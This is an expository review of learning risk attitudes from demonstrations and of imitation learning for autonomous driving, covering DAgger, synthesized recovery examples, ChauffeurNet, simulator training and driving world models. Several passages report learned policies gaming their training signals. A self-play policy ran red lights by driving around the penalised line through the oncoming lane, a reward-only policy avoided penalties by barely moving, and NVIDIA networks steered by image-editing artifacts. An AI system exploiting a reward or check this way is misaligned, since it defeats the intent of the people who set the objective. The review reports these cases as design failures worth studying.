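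Singh and colleagues tested the idea on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They had to follow a lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car had a 30 percent chance each of doing nothing, accelerating or braking, and a 10 percent chance of changing lanes. The participants knew the possible maneuvers but not their probabilities. They practiced for a minute, then drove for a minute to provide training data and another minute to test the predictions.

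Removing odds step by step becomes intractable when each decision depends on later ones. For the game, Singh and colleagues therefore fitted the cost weights and the envelope together, choosing the values that made the observed driving most likely. The estimate is then no longer guaranteed to contain the true envelope. They compared the fitted model with a risk-neutral model that used the same features and the true odds.

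The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the lead car better than the risk-neutral model for all ten participants, by 2.6 to 22 percent. The largest gain was for a participant who stayed about six car lengths behind. The model's envelope for this driver put the chance of the lead car braking at roughly 50 to 85 percent, but the true probability was 30 percent. At one point the gap closed to less than four car lengths, so a collision was possible. The risk-sensitive model gave a probability of about 89 percent to the driver then braking, while the risk-neutral model favored movements that would have closed the gap further. The risk-sensitive model did clearly worse at four moments, all when the cars were far apart.

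These results come from one minute of driving per person, with no risk of injury, but they show that modeling risk attitude helps most near a collision, where predictions matter most. They separate cost from risk aversion less clearly. Singh and colleagues argue that changing the cost weights alone can't explain the improvement, because both models gave this participant similar weights. But the weight on getting too close was 0.092 in the risk-sensitive model and 0.047 in the risk-neutral one, so the better-fitting model differed in both the odds and the cost it used.

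### Learning a utility function

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) assumes that the learner already knows the reward and infers only the utility function. The utility applies to the total reward of a whole run, so the best action can depend on how much a person has already earned. In the paper's example, someone chooses between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Many people would take the gamble if they already had €1,000 but refuse it if they had nothing. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that behavior depends only on the current state, so they can't represent such a person.

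In one study, 15 people, mostly colleagues from the researchers' lab, said what they would do in a five-step problem with different amounts already collected. Ten made choices that depended on the amount. This is evidence against models in which choices depend only on the current state, but it doesn't show that people maximize expected utility.

Many utility functions fit demonstrations from a single environment. In the village, set the utility of a fall to 0 and the utility of the quickest safe arrival to 1. Refusing the mountain road at a risk of 1 in 1,000 shows that the utility of the long road is at least 0.999, and every value from there up to 1 fits. If the village widens the road and cuts the risk to 1 in 100,000, a driver whose utility for the long road is 0.9995 switches to the mountain road, but one whose utility is 0.999999 doesn't. Lazzati and Metelli prove that utilities which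 fit the same demonstrations can lead to different choices after a change in the dynamics or the reward. Even in the original environment, a nearly optimal policy under one fitting utility can be much worse under another.

As with reward functions, demonstrations from several environments help, because each new set of odds narrows the range of possible utilities. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a learner can identify the utility exactly if it sees every optimal policy for every possible combination of dynamics and reward. Nobody can collect that much data, and it would have to include environments where falls are possible.

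The confound between the size of a loss and aversion to risk matters less if the demonstrator maximizes expected utility. As long as the possible outcomes stay the same, the learner needs only the utility of a fall, not the reason it is so low. A loss of 10,000 units with a linear utility function and a loss of 1,000 with a sharply curved one can lead to the same choices at any odds. The confound becomes a problem when people also misjudge or distort the odds, and Singh and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1953 in which people depart from expected utility.

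### Fixing the attitude or asking about it

Someone may avoid a place because it is unpredictable, even if it is good on average. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) therefore learns a distribution of rewards for each state and action instead of a single number. The learner looks for rewards under which the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learner to get a total reward above any given level. This is a stronger requirement than a better average.

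In a small grid world, a risk-averse demonstrator could reach a reliable goal or one whose reward varied widely, and it chose the reliable goal in nine of ten runs. From these runs, the method recovered both goals' high average rewards and the variability of the unreliable one, while a standard Bayesian method missed the variability.

This works because Wu and colleagues fix the demonstrator's risk attitude in advance, usually by assuming that the demonstrator evaluates choices by the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes. If the learner assumes too little caution, it has to explain the avoidance by inferring a reward that is worse or more variable than the real one. Wu and colleagues report that the exact assumption matters little as long as it is not far from the demonstrator's real attitude, and they leave learning that attitude to future work.

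Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, try to learn a person's cost function and risk attitude together by choosing which problems the person faces. The learner has a finite list of candidate pairs that includes the true one. After each answer, it calculates how much worse the person's choice was than the best choice under each candidate, and it lowers the probability of candidates with large gaps. It then looks for the problem on which the most probable candidates disagree most. In simulations, this found the true pair much faster than choosing problems at random. The simulated person never made a mistake, but a real person would.

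Cheng and colleagues prove that for any two candidates, some problem tells them apart, as long as outcomes have at least three different costs. With only two costs, the method can't work. If every road ends in either a punctual arrival or a fall, any driver picks the road where a fall is least likely, no matter how bad a fall is for her or how cautious she is. The late arrival by the long road adds the third cost that makes her choices informative.

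However, the most informative problems can be the least acceptable ones. To distinguish the risk-neutral driver in the table from the one who looks at the worst 10 percent, the learner could offer to save them 3,000 units if they take a 1 in 2 chance of a fall. The risk-neutral driver would refuse, and the other would accept. The learner should pose this choice only as a hypothetical question.

### From small gambles to catastrophes

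*Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows why a learner that assumes people maximize the expected utility of wealth can't measure risk aversion on small gambles and apply it to the ravine. Under that assumption, a person who would turn down a 50–50 bet of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth would also turn down a 50–50 bet of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

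Because she refuses the bet, the $110 she might gain is worth no more to her than the $100 she might lose, so the average dollar gained is worth at most 10/11 as much as the average dollar lost. If her utility is concave, a dollar when she is $110 richer is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar when she is $100 poorer. She would also refuse the bet if she were $210 richer, so the value of a dollar falls again to at most 10/11 of its previous level, and so on. By the time she is about $8,700 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 2 percent of what it was at the start. Even an enormous gain is then worth too little to make up for a moderate loss.

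The theorem doesn't assume a formula for the utility function, and it applies even if a person refuses the small bet only over a range of wealth. Someone who turns down a 50–50 bet of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000 would also turn down a 50–50 bet of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670 when she has $340,000.

Rabin concludes that diminishing utility of wealth can explain why people insure against large losses but not why they avoid small bets. The better explanation for avoiding small bets is loss aversion, meaning that people mind losses from their present position more than they value equal gains. People also tend to judge each gamble in isolation.

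Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, reply that the theorem applies only when utility depends on final wealth. If it depends on the income from each choice, refusing a small bet doesn't show how a person would value money when she is richer, so the theorem's chain of steps can't begin. One of their examples is a utility function that is curved between a loss of $100 and a gain of $100 and straight beyond that. A person with this function refuses to risk $100 for $110 but accepts a 50–50 bet of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,700. Cox and Sadiraj acknowledge a drawback of the simple version of this model, which is that the amount people invest in risky assets wouldn't depend on their wealth.

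Models that distort the odds may have the same problem. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to general theories that drop expected utility. Singh and colleagues cite Rabin's theorem as a drawback of a popular utility-based measure of risk. Their coherent measures extrapolate more moderately, but mainly because one of the four rules that define them requires a person to pay exactly twice as much to avoid twice the loss.

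For a catastrophe, the choice of model therefore matters more than the data. Suppose a learner sees someone refuse the bet of losing $100 or gaining $110 and has to predict how much she would pay to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000, an average loss of $10. Three models fit the refusal but predict different amounts. A standard curved utility of wealth, U(x) = −e^(−ax), predicts about $2,500 if the refusal was a close call, and more if it wasn't. Cox and Sadiraj's function predicts about $14. The average of the worst 95 percent of outcomes, which is just cautious enough to explain the refusal, predicts $10.50.

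Choices about 50–50 bets don't show how a person treats rare events. Someone who treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss as 1 in 100 would pay more to avoid it, but no number of coin flips would reveal this. A learner needs to see choices about rare, large losses, such as buying insurance or safety equipment, and careful people's driving logs contain few such choices with known odds.

### Whether a machine should copy a person's attitude to risk

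The case for copying a person's risk aversion is strongest when that person bears the loss. Cheng and colleagues have in mind automated financial advisers, which ought to invest a cautious client's savings cautiously even if a bolder plan would earn more on average. Lazzati and Metelli similarly define imitation as performing well under the person's own utility function. A machine's estimate of the odds may be wrong, so it is also sensible for it to guard against the worst of several plausible odds.

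But some caution that is reasonable in a single choice becomes wasteful when a machine repeats it. Rabin considers 100 separate 50–50 bets of losing $100 or gaining $200. Together they gain $5,000 on average, with a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing anything. A machine that copied its owner's refusal of one such bet 100 times would give up that average gain to avoid a tiny chance of loss. A company that runs 1,000 trips a day on the mountain road is in a similar position. Its accidents are fairly predictable, at about one fall a day, so its decision should depend on how bad a fall is and not on anyone's attitude to risk. This holds only for accidents that happen independently. If the company has the odds wrong, it has them wrong on every trip, so caution about the odds remains worthwhile.

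Copying can also reproduce mistakes. For another participant in the driving game, the fitted envelope gave the lead car a very low chance of braking, although the car braked 30 percent of the time. A machine that drove with this envelope would be badly prepared for braking, the event most likely to cause a collision. It could still use the envelope to predict what that participant will do, which was one of Singh and colleagues' aims.

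It would be better to copy a person's preferences and correct her beliefs, but the envelope mixes the two. The cautious participant may have believed that the lead car braked more than half the time, or may have known the odds and chosen to leave a wide margin. Nobody told the participants the odds, so we can't tell which is true from their driving. It would help to tell them the odds and see whether the gap changed, much as Killeen gave some motorcycle taxi passengers figures on how well helmets work.

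## Recovery examples and synthesized collisions for driving

Even with an exact measure of how much the village drivers fear the ravine, a machine could drive into it, because their log has almost no examples of steering back from the edge. The fifth way to handle this gap in the data is to create the examples that careful drivers don't provide.

Manufactured examples are useful because a machine makes mistakes that its demonstrators didn't make. It will therefore reach states that they never recorded, and it has to act when it gets there. An engineer can often work out the right action for such a state without anyone having an accident, and without knowing how bad an accident would be. Staying inside the demonstrated data doesn't help a car that a gust of wind has already pushed outside it, and a mentor or supervisor can help only if one is available at that moment. Manufactured examples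 are ready before the car sets out. They also take little work to make, since software can turn one photograph of a road into a dozen views from positions where no driver has been.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a cloned policy chooses a wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the demonstrator visits, and a journey lasts T steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would make about Tε of them per journey. But mistakes lead to more mistakes as the car drifts away from the recorded states, so one at the first step can spoil the whole journey, and one at the halfway point can spoil half of it.

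*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that if each step costs between 0 and 1, a cloned policy that errs with probability ε on the states the demonstrator visits has at most T²ε more total cost than the demonstrator over T steps. In some tasks, the extra cost does grow with the square of the journey's length. For example, suppose a car makes its first mistake with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step and never returns to the road afterward. On average, it spends about 48 steps off the road in a journey of 1,000 steps, and about 187 in a journey of 2,000.

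Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to slow this growth. The expert labels the states that the learner reaches over several rounds of driving and training, and the algorithm returns the policy that did best on test data. The first few policies drive badly and visit states that later ones won't, so the expert can do some of the driving herself in early rounds.

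For DAgger, the extra cost is at most uTε, plus an amount that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in states that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can always get the car back on course within five steps, u is about 5. With the same numbers as before, uTε is about half a step per journey of 1,000 steps, while T²ε is 100 steps.

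This improvement depends on the expert being able to undo mistakes. Ross and colleagues point out that in the worst case u is as large as T, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. One wrong turn beside the ravine can be as bad as a fall, so the guarantee there depends on the unknown value of falling.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes another weakness of DAgger, which is that it counts every disagreement with the expert equally. After a car drives off a cliff, the expert's answer might be "go straight" at every remaining step, which is easy to predict. A policy that drives off the cliff at the start would then disagree with the expert only once, so DAgger might learn it.

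Ross and Bagnell's alternative, AggreVaTe, trains on costs instead of agreement with the expert. The learner drives until a random moment, tries some action, and hands over to the expert, who finishes the journey. The algorithm records the total cost from that moment on and learns to choose actions after which the expert does well. If an action makes a fall inevitable even with the expert driving, the algorithm learns to avoid it. But someone has to supply the cost of a fall, either by letting the car go over the edge and scoring the result or by estimating it. Ross and Bagnell suggest that even a crude estimate, such as "it's very expensive to drive off the cliff", may improve the policy.

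They also admit a case in which AggreVaTe fails. An expert can reach her goal by a short, narrow road between cliffs or by a longer, safe one, and she is skilled enough to take the narrow road. No policy available to the learner can drive the narrow road without falling, though some could drive the long one. AggreVaTe judges each action by how well the expert would do afterwards, so it may send the learner up the narrow road, where the learner eventually falls. The village drivers avoid this problem only because they take the long road themselves.

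### Shifted images and side cameras

Engineers had been making recovery examples for two decades before DAgger. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University along a 400-meter path through a wood at half a meter per second. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, seen from many positions and angles. He planned to train later versions on real images while a person drove, and warned that the network would then need examples of returning to the center of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

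The next version solved this problem with software. In Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the computer shifts and rotates each camera image to make 14 more, showing the view if the van were up to 1.25 meters to one side and pointing up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, it changes the driver's steering direction to one that would return the van to the point she was heading for. After five minutes of training on these images while a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van by itself at up to 20 miles per hour.

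Pomerleau soon used the same approach for other road users. The network saw few or no passing cars in a four-minute training run, and it could drive erratically when one appeared later. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, therefore modeled what such rare events look like and added them to the training images. After training on two miles of highway, a network drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

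NVIDIA applied the method to much larger networks. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) put three cameras behind the windshield, though the trained network steers using only the center one. The left and right cameras recorded what the center camera would have seen if the car had been off to one side, and software generated the intermediate shifts and the rotations. The researchers labeled each altered image with the steering command that would return the car to its proper position and direction in two seconds.

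Trained on about 72 hours of recorded driving, the network steered for roughly 98 percent of a typical local trip, not counting lane changes and turns. If each human takeover lasts six seconds, as the researchers assumed in their simulations, that is about one takeover every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles on a multi-lane highway without a takeover.

Recovery examples help only with the kinds of error they show. NVIDIA's team first tried the idea on a small wheeled robot, which followed a bicycle path for a few tens of meters and then drifted off. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the training images included sideways shifts but no rotations, so the network could correct its position but not its direction. Once the team added rotated images, the robot stayed on the path.

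Like the expert's labels in DAgger, these examples don't show how bad it is to leave the road. The corrected steering depends on where the car is and where it should be, so it is the same beside a meadow as beside a ravine. A careful driver would return to her lane faster beside the ravine, or slow down before reaching it. The two-second rule removes that difference, which was the only evidence of how large the loss would be.

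### ChauffeurNet

ChauffeurNet, a driving network from the self-driving car company Waymo, also learned from synthesized collisions. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, first trained it by imitation alone, on about 30 million examples from 60 days of continuous driving. The network still got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit the car, when it could have driven around.

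The network takes a drawing of the scene from above, showing the road, the traffic lights and the intended route, with other road users as boxes. It outputs a path for the next two seconds. Because the input is a drawing, the software can easily produce new examples by redrawing the scene with the car somewhere else.

To make an altered example, the software takes a stretch of recorded driving and keeps its start and end fixed. It moves the midpoint by up to half a meter along each axis and turns the car there by up to 60 degrees either way. It then fits a smooth path through the three points and discards the path if it curves too sharply for a car to follow. In the second half of the path, the car returns to where the human was going. Some of the altered paths run into other road users or leave the road, and Bansal and colleagues deliberately kept these. They gave each altered example a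 tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

The return paths teach recovery, but a path that runs into a parked car is a bad example unless something marks it as bad. Bansal and colleagues therefore added penalties to the training objective. For each future moment, the network estimates how likely the car is to cover each pixel of the drawing. The collision penalty is

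(1/WH) × Σ B(x, y) × Obj(x, y),

where B(x, y) is that probability, Obj(x, y) is 1 if another road user occupies the pixel and 0 if not, and W and H are the drawing's width and height in pixels. A second penalty does the same for pixels outside the road, and a third for straying from the intended path.

The penalties need the altered paths to work. Recorded driving contains no collisions, so once the network predicts positions close to the human's, the overlap is practically zero and the collision penalty has practically no effect. But the imitation part of the objective rewards the network for copying the altered paths, including their collisions. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of weakening imitation. One halved its weight for all examples, and the other, "imitation dropout", switched it off for a random half of them.

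They compared five versions in simulation. Each added one change to the version before it, except the last two, which were alternatives to each other. All five stopped at stop signs and red lights and followed their lane. The table shows two harder tests, with 20 runs each. In one, the car had to get around a parked vehicle. In the other, it started out of position on the approach to a curve and had to recover.

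| Version | Parked vehicle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Hit it in about half the runs, got stuck in some others | Never |
| With altered paths | Hit it in about half the runs | Half the runs |
| With altered paths and penalties | Hit it in about half the runs | Half the runs |
| The same, with imitation at half weight | Hit it in about half the runs | Every run |
| The same, with imitation dropout | Hit it in 10 percent of runs | Every run |

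Altered paths alone taught the car to recover at low speed, but didn't stop it from hitting the parked vehicle. Adding the penalties at the same weight as imitation made little difference to either result, and they began to matter only when imitation was given less weight. The 10 percent in the last row may be close to the best possible, because in some runs the car approached too fast for any driver to get around the parked vehicle.

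The car did worse in a third test, where it approached a slower car from behind. Some versions braked to a stop and stayed there, and most collided when the difference in speed was greatest. The version with imitation at half weight did better than the one with dropout, which tried to pass the slow car in two runs and grazed the edge of the road. With only 20 runs per test, small differences mean little, but the improvements in recovery and around the parked vehicle are large.

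The final version also drove a real car, which handled stop signs and turns. Bansal and colleagues say it wasn't yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. It drove far better than the version trained by imitation alone, but it predicted recorded human driving less accurately. Choosing between them by how closely they matched careful human drivers would therefore have favored the worse version.

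### What the penalties measure

In ChauffeurNet, the model learns that collisions are bad only from the penalties. Engineers chose the weight of these penalties by how well the model drove in tests, not by estimating how bad a collision is. Halving the imitation weight and switching imitation off for half the examples both increase the penalties' relative weight by the same amount on average, but the model kept hitting the parked vehicle with the first method and mostly avoided it with the second.

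The formula also measures the area of overlap rather than harm. Each pixel covers a square 20 centimeters wide. Driving over a pedestrian whose box is 60 centimeters wide and long overlaps 9 occupied pixels at any one moment. Scraping 20 centimeters into the side of a parked car 5 meters long overlaps 25, so its penalty is almost three times as large. The formula doesn't include speed, so a bump in a parking lot and a crash at full speed can receive the same penalty.

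The penalty for leaving the road has the same limitation. It divides the drawing into road and everything else, so it treats a grass verge and the ravine as equally bad. On most trips this does no harm, because the car should stay off both. But suppose a truck blocks the village road, with a meadow on one side and the ravine on the other. A car that has to swerve should choose the meadow, but this penalty gives it no reason to. An engineer could draw the ravine in a different shade and give it a larger weight, but she would have to decide how much larger.

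### Whether manufactured examples teach odd driving

The main objection to these methods is that a machine may learn the wrong thing from examples nobody drove. In *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021) worry that artificial corrections could contaminate the driving style they want to copy, especially when there is little real data. They left such corrections out, so their experiments don't measure this effect. Instead, they added steep penalties for leaving the lane or reaching the car in front. In simulation, a cloned policy drifted out of its lane within seconds, while the policy with penalties stayed in. Engineers again chose the penalty weight, in this case 1,000.

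Another answer is to have the expert make the recovery examples. In *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios*, Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) disturbed the controls of a simulated car for one second in every eight while an expert drove it. They recorded how the expert got back on course and deleted the disturbed seconds, so that the learner would copy the recovery but not the error that led to it. This significantly improved the learned policy. The method is reasonable in a simulator, but few people would agree to have their steering disturbed near a real hazard such as a ravine.

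The best evidence for the objection comes from NVIDIA. Its engineers tested new networks in a simulator that replays real video and alters each frame to show what the camera would have seen from the simulated car's position. In mid-2019, the networks' scores in this simulator kept rising while their driving on real roads became less stable. Bojarski and colleagues found a clue in some test videos that mistakenly included lane changes. Networks trained only to stay in their lane copied those lane changes perfectly.

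The networks were using traces of the image editing. The software that shifts an image treats the ground as flat, so it distorts anything standing above it, such as a lamppost. The distortion shows how far the software has shifted the view from the human driver's path. In training, the correct steering always led back to that path, so a network could learn to steer in whatever direction made the distortion disappear. This worked in the simulator, which edited images in the same way, but images of real roads don't have these distortions. Networks picked up the traces even from artificial images of a flat world, where they were too subtle for people to see.

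To measure the problem, the team drove the same stretch of highway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right edge, and ran each network on both recordings. A network that looks at the road should choose the same position in the lane both times, which they scored as 0 percent. A network that exactly follows the human driver's position scored 100 percent. If the human was a meter off center and the network was half a meter off center on the same side, the score was 50 percent. Many of their networks scored above 50 percent.

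The remedy was to train the networks to steer toward the center of the lane, which people marked in each recording, instead of toward the human's path. Human drivers typically wander about 20 centimeters from the center, so the distortion no longer reliably showed which way to steer. The scores fell below 5 percent, and the networks drove very well on real roads. By 2020, the system could steer for about 500 kilometers of highway, on average, before a person had to take over.

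ALVINN had a similar problem without any edited images. One network learned to follow a dirt road by the position of a ditch on its right, and it swerved from side to side when it drove back the other way. A network can rely on any cue that goes with the right answer in training, so engineers have to test for this whether the training examples are manufactured or real. Bansal and colleagues tested ChauffeurNet in simulation by removing stop signs and other vehicles from its drawings, and the car stopped only when a sign or vehicle required it to.

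So the objection is a reason to make the examples carefully and test the results on real roads or in a simulator that doesn't share their flaws. A harder limit is that ChauffeurNet's altered paths stay close to paths that people drove. In new and rare situations, ChauffeurNet sometimes became too aggressive, for example by trying to pass a slow vehicle. The same method applied to the village log would produce many near misses on the long road and none on the mountain road. Bansal and colleagues expect that further progress will require thoroughly exploring rare and difficult situations in simulation, where a car can also learn by crashing.

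## Crashes in simulators and driving world models

A simulator lets a driving policy crash without hurting anyone. The policy picks an action, the simulator computes where the car and everyone else will be a moment later, and a rule that engineers wrote subtracts a penalty if the car overlaps something solid. Reinforcement learning then attributes the penalty to the steering and braking that led to the crash. The policy learns from collisions it caused itself, unlike ChauffeurNet, which learned from collisions generated by software. How much the policy learns depends on whether dangerous situations come up, whether they end as they would on a real road, and how large the penalty is.

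### Adding a collision penalty to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy at Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The policy maximizes

expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the recorded action,

where λ sets the weight of imitation. In situations that fill the recordings, the second term does most of the teaching. In rare ones, the policy has to rely on the reward.

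The reward covers only safety. It is zero as long as the car stays at least a meter from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and it falls by one unit for each meter of clearance lost. Touching another vehicle therefore brings a penalty of 1 unit per time step. The penalty for leaving the road reaches its maximum of 2 units one meter past the edge. Like ChauffeurNet's penalty, it is the same for a ravine as for a grass verge, and it can be twice the penalty for scraping a truck. But because the penalty is gradual, the reward starts to fall before the car hits anything. A flat penalty of 1 for each collision or road departure led to more failures.

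Most driving is uneventful, so Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to find segments in which an existing planner would probably crash or nearly crash. The table shows policies trained on the hardest tenth of the segments. A failure is a segment with at least one collision or road departure.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the recorded driver |
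|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation inside the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The policy trained on both imitation and reward failed 38 percent less often than the better form of imitation on the hardest segments, but it had no advantage across all segments. The policy trained on reward alone swerved, braked abruptly and covered much less ground. A parked car earns zero, the highest reward available, so the reward gave this policy no incentive to make progress, as with the lunar lander that never landed. Imitation gives the combined policy that incentive, and a small extra reward for progress made it cover significantly more distance with little loss of safety. A large extra reward made it drive worse.

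Some of the remaining failures came from the simulator, where other road users repeated their recorded movements regardless of what the car did. In 15 of the 40 failures of the combined policy that Lu and colleagues examined, a replayed road user ran into the car after it left the recorded path, though a real driver might have braked.

### Traffic that reacts

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replayed traffic to stepping into a video that doesn't respond to what you do. The company now uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic responds, and it reports tens of billions of simulated miles. It also trains a separate AI critic to find bad driving on the road and in simulation. In the car, an independent system checks each planned path and can block one that risks a collision.

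Another way to get reactive traffic is self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the moving cars. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy this way on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, without any human driving data. The policy gathered 57 years of driving experience in 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. Their approach followed Gigaflow, a 2025 system whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometers between incidents.

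The Tartu policy learned some rules without being rewarded for following them. It changed lanes in time in all but one of 128 tests that began in the wrong lane for a turn. But it also learned to avoid a penalty while still running red lights. The simulator penalized crossing a line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues saw this in about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. A simulator's penalties apply only to the events its programmers defined, and this one didn't cover the danger of a head-on collision in the oncoming lane.

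These simulators represent the world as outlines on a map. A driving world model instead learns from video to generate what the car's sensors would record if the car followed a given path. Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system already trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's model can therefore generate scenes that its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road or a flooded cul-de-sac. It can also rerun a recorded drive with the car taking a different route.

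Generating a scene doesn't guarantee that the car will handle it. The Chinese trade column *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May 2026 because some could not avoid standing water, and 3,871 in June because some might drive into closed construction zones. The column warns against blaming the world model for these failures. A car may enter a closed zone because it misses the signs, or because it sees them but prioritizes avoiding something else, and the two faults need different repairs.

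### Making dangerous scenes

A simulator that starts from logs of ordinary driving will mostly produce ordinary driving. Researchers therefore alter the logs to create dangerous situations, usually by changing what another vehicle does.

KING, which Hanselmann and colleagues published in 2022, finds crashes by gradient search. It models each vehicle's motion with simple equations, so software can calculate how a small change in another driver's steering or acceleration would affect that driver's distance from the car under test. KING adjusts the other drivers' controls to close the distance, reruns the scene and repeats until there is a crash.

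Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, object that searches of this kind often produce the same few types of failure and don't let the engineer choose the type. They instead worked backward from the crash, starting with a moment in a car's recorded path from nuScenes, a collection of ordinary city driving. They placed an attacking vehicle where it would have to be for a rear-end collision, for example, and fitted a smooth path from that vehicle's real starting point to the collision. They discarded paths that left the road or hit someone else on the way. The resulting dataset, COLLIDE, has 8,586 collisions of five types.

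A model trained on COLLIDE produced a collision in 81 percent of attempts, compared with 25 percent for the best rival. But when Chen and colleagues used its scenes to tune an existing rule-based planner, the scenes helped only a little. The planner's collision rate fell from 27.8 to 20.8 percent for left turns across traffic and from 72.6 to 70.4 percent for rear-end scenes, but rose from 8.1 to 8.7 percent for lane changes. They adjusted only a handful of the planner's settings, so a policy with more settings to adjust might have improved more.

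Generated attackers also tend to behave unlike people. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared generated crashes with reconstructions of real ones. In the last four seconds before a real crash, drivers mostly brake, and brake harder as the impact approaches. Attackers from two earlier generators mostly sped up. A policy trained against such attackers could learn that other drivers never try to avoid a collision.

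Real crash records are too few and too varied to train a generator directly, so Peng and colleagues' system, CrashSim, uses them as a reference library. Given an ordinary scene, a vision-language model identifies a plausible conflict, taking into account how common each type of crash is in the US. CrashSim then looks up a similar real crash and uses its timing to steer a generator trained on ordinary driving. The attacker forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk, responds and then crashes, with these stages in about the same proportions as in real crashes. Peng and colleagues made more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenes this way and used them to test five planners, but did not train any planner on them.

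### Learning only from survivors

COLLIDE and CrashSim generate vehicle paths, so a collision occurs when two vehicle outlines overlap. A video world model has no such rule and has to learn from its training videos what happens when a car keeps moving toward a van. Nearly all recorded encounters of this sort end well, because the people who collect driving data are careful. The recordings contain some dangerous moments, but nearly always ones that everybody survived, which *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls a survivorship bias.

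*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* measured the effect with dashcam videos of 100 real accidents. Two earlier world models, Vista and GEM, received a frame from shortly before each impact and the path the car actually took. They had to generate what came next, including how the other road users would move. People who didn't know which model had made a video then judged whether it showed a collision.

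Starting half a second before impact, when there was little uncertainty left about the outcome, Vista generated a collision in 9 percent of the scenes and GEM in 12 percent. In many of the other videos, the car slowed or left the path the researchers had specified. In others, the vehicle ahead moved at exactly the car's speed, so the gap between them never closed, or the scene froze. In one case, a van that was about to hit the car from the side vanished.

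The researchers then trained their own model on ordinary driving and accident videos, with crashes in about 41 percent of the training samples. They gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users, which are small but matter most. Half a second before impact, this model generated the collision in 86 percent of the scenes.

A model could reach that figure by predicting crashes everywhere, so the researchers also tested all three on uneventful clips. On 50 such clips from the same accident collection, the new model generated a false collision in 8 percent and the earlier models in 2 percent. On 100 clips from nuScenes, none of the models did so in more than 1 percent. This shows that the new model responds to the situation, not just to the look of accident footage. But crashes are far rarer on the road than in this test. If 1 clip in 10,000 led to a crash, a model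 with the 86 and 8 percent rates would produce about 930 false collisions for every correct one. A sample of 100 clips is too small to show whether the false-collision rate in ordinary traffic is low enough.

### When the penalty never applies

A car can use a world model to compare plans. It generates the future that would follow from each plan, scores the results and takes the plan with the best score. The researchers scored each future with the formula

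R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12,

where T measures how long the car keeps a safe distance, P is appropriate progress and C is comfort, each between 0 and 1. S is the penalty for a collision. It equals 1 if the car never comes within half a meter of anyone. Otherwise it is half the fraction of the four-second future that passes before that happens, so a collision after two seconds multiplies the score by a quarter.

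In one recorded scene, a pedestrian dummy was crossing in front of a van. With the new model's predictions, driving on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98. With Vista's predictions, driving on scored 0.75 and braking scored 0.59, so the same formula selected driving on. A predicted future scores at most 0.5 if S detects a collision in it, so S can't have detected one in Vista's prediction for driving on, and a larger collision penalty would have made no difference.

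Penalizing the approach to danger instead of the crash worked for Rahtz and colleagues because their network could correctly show the approach to the platform's edge. But Vista often generates a gap that never closes, so neither a crash penalty nor a penalty for getting too close would apply.

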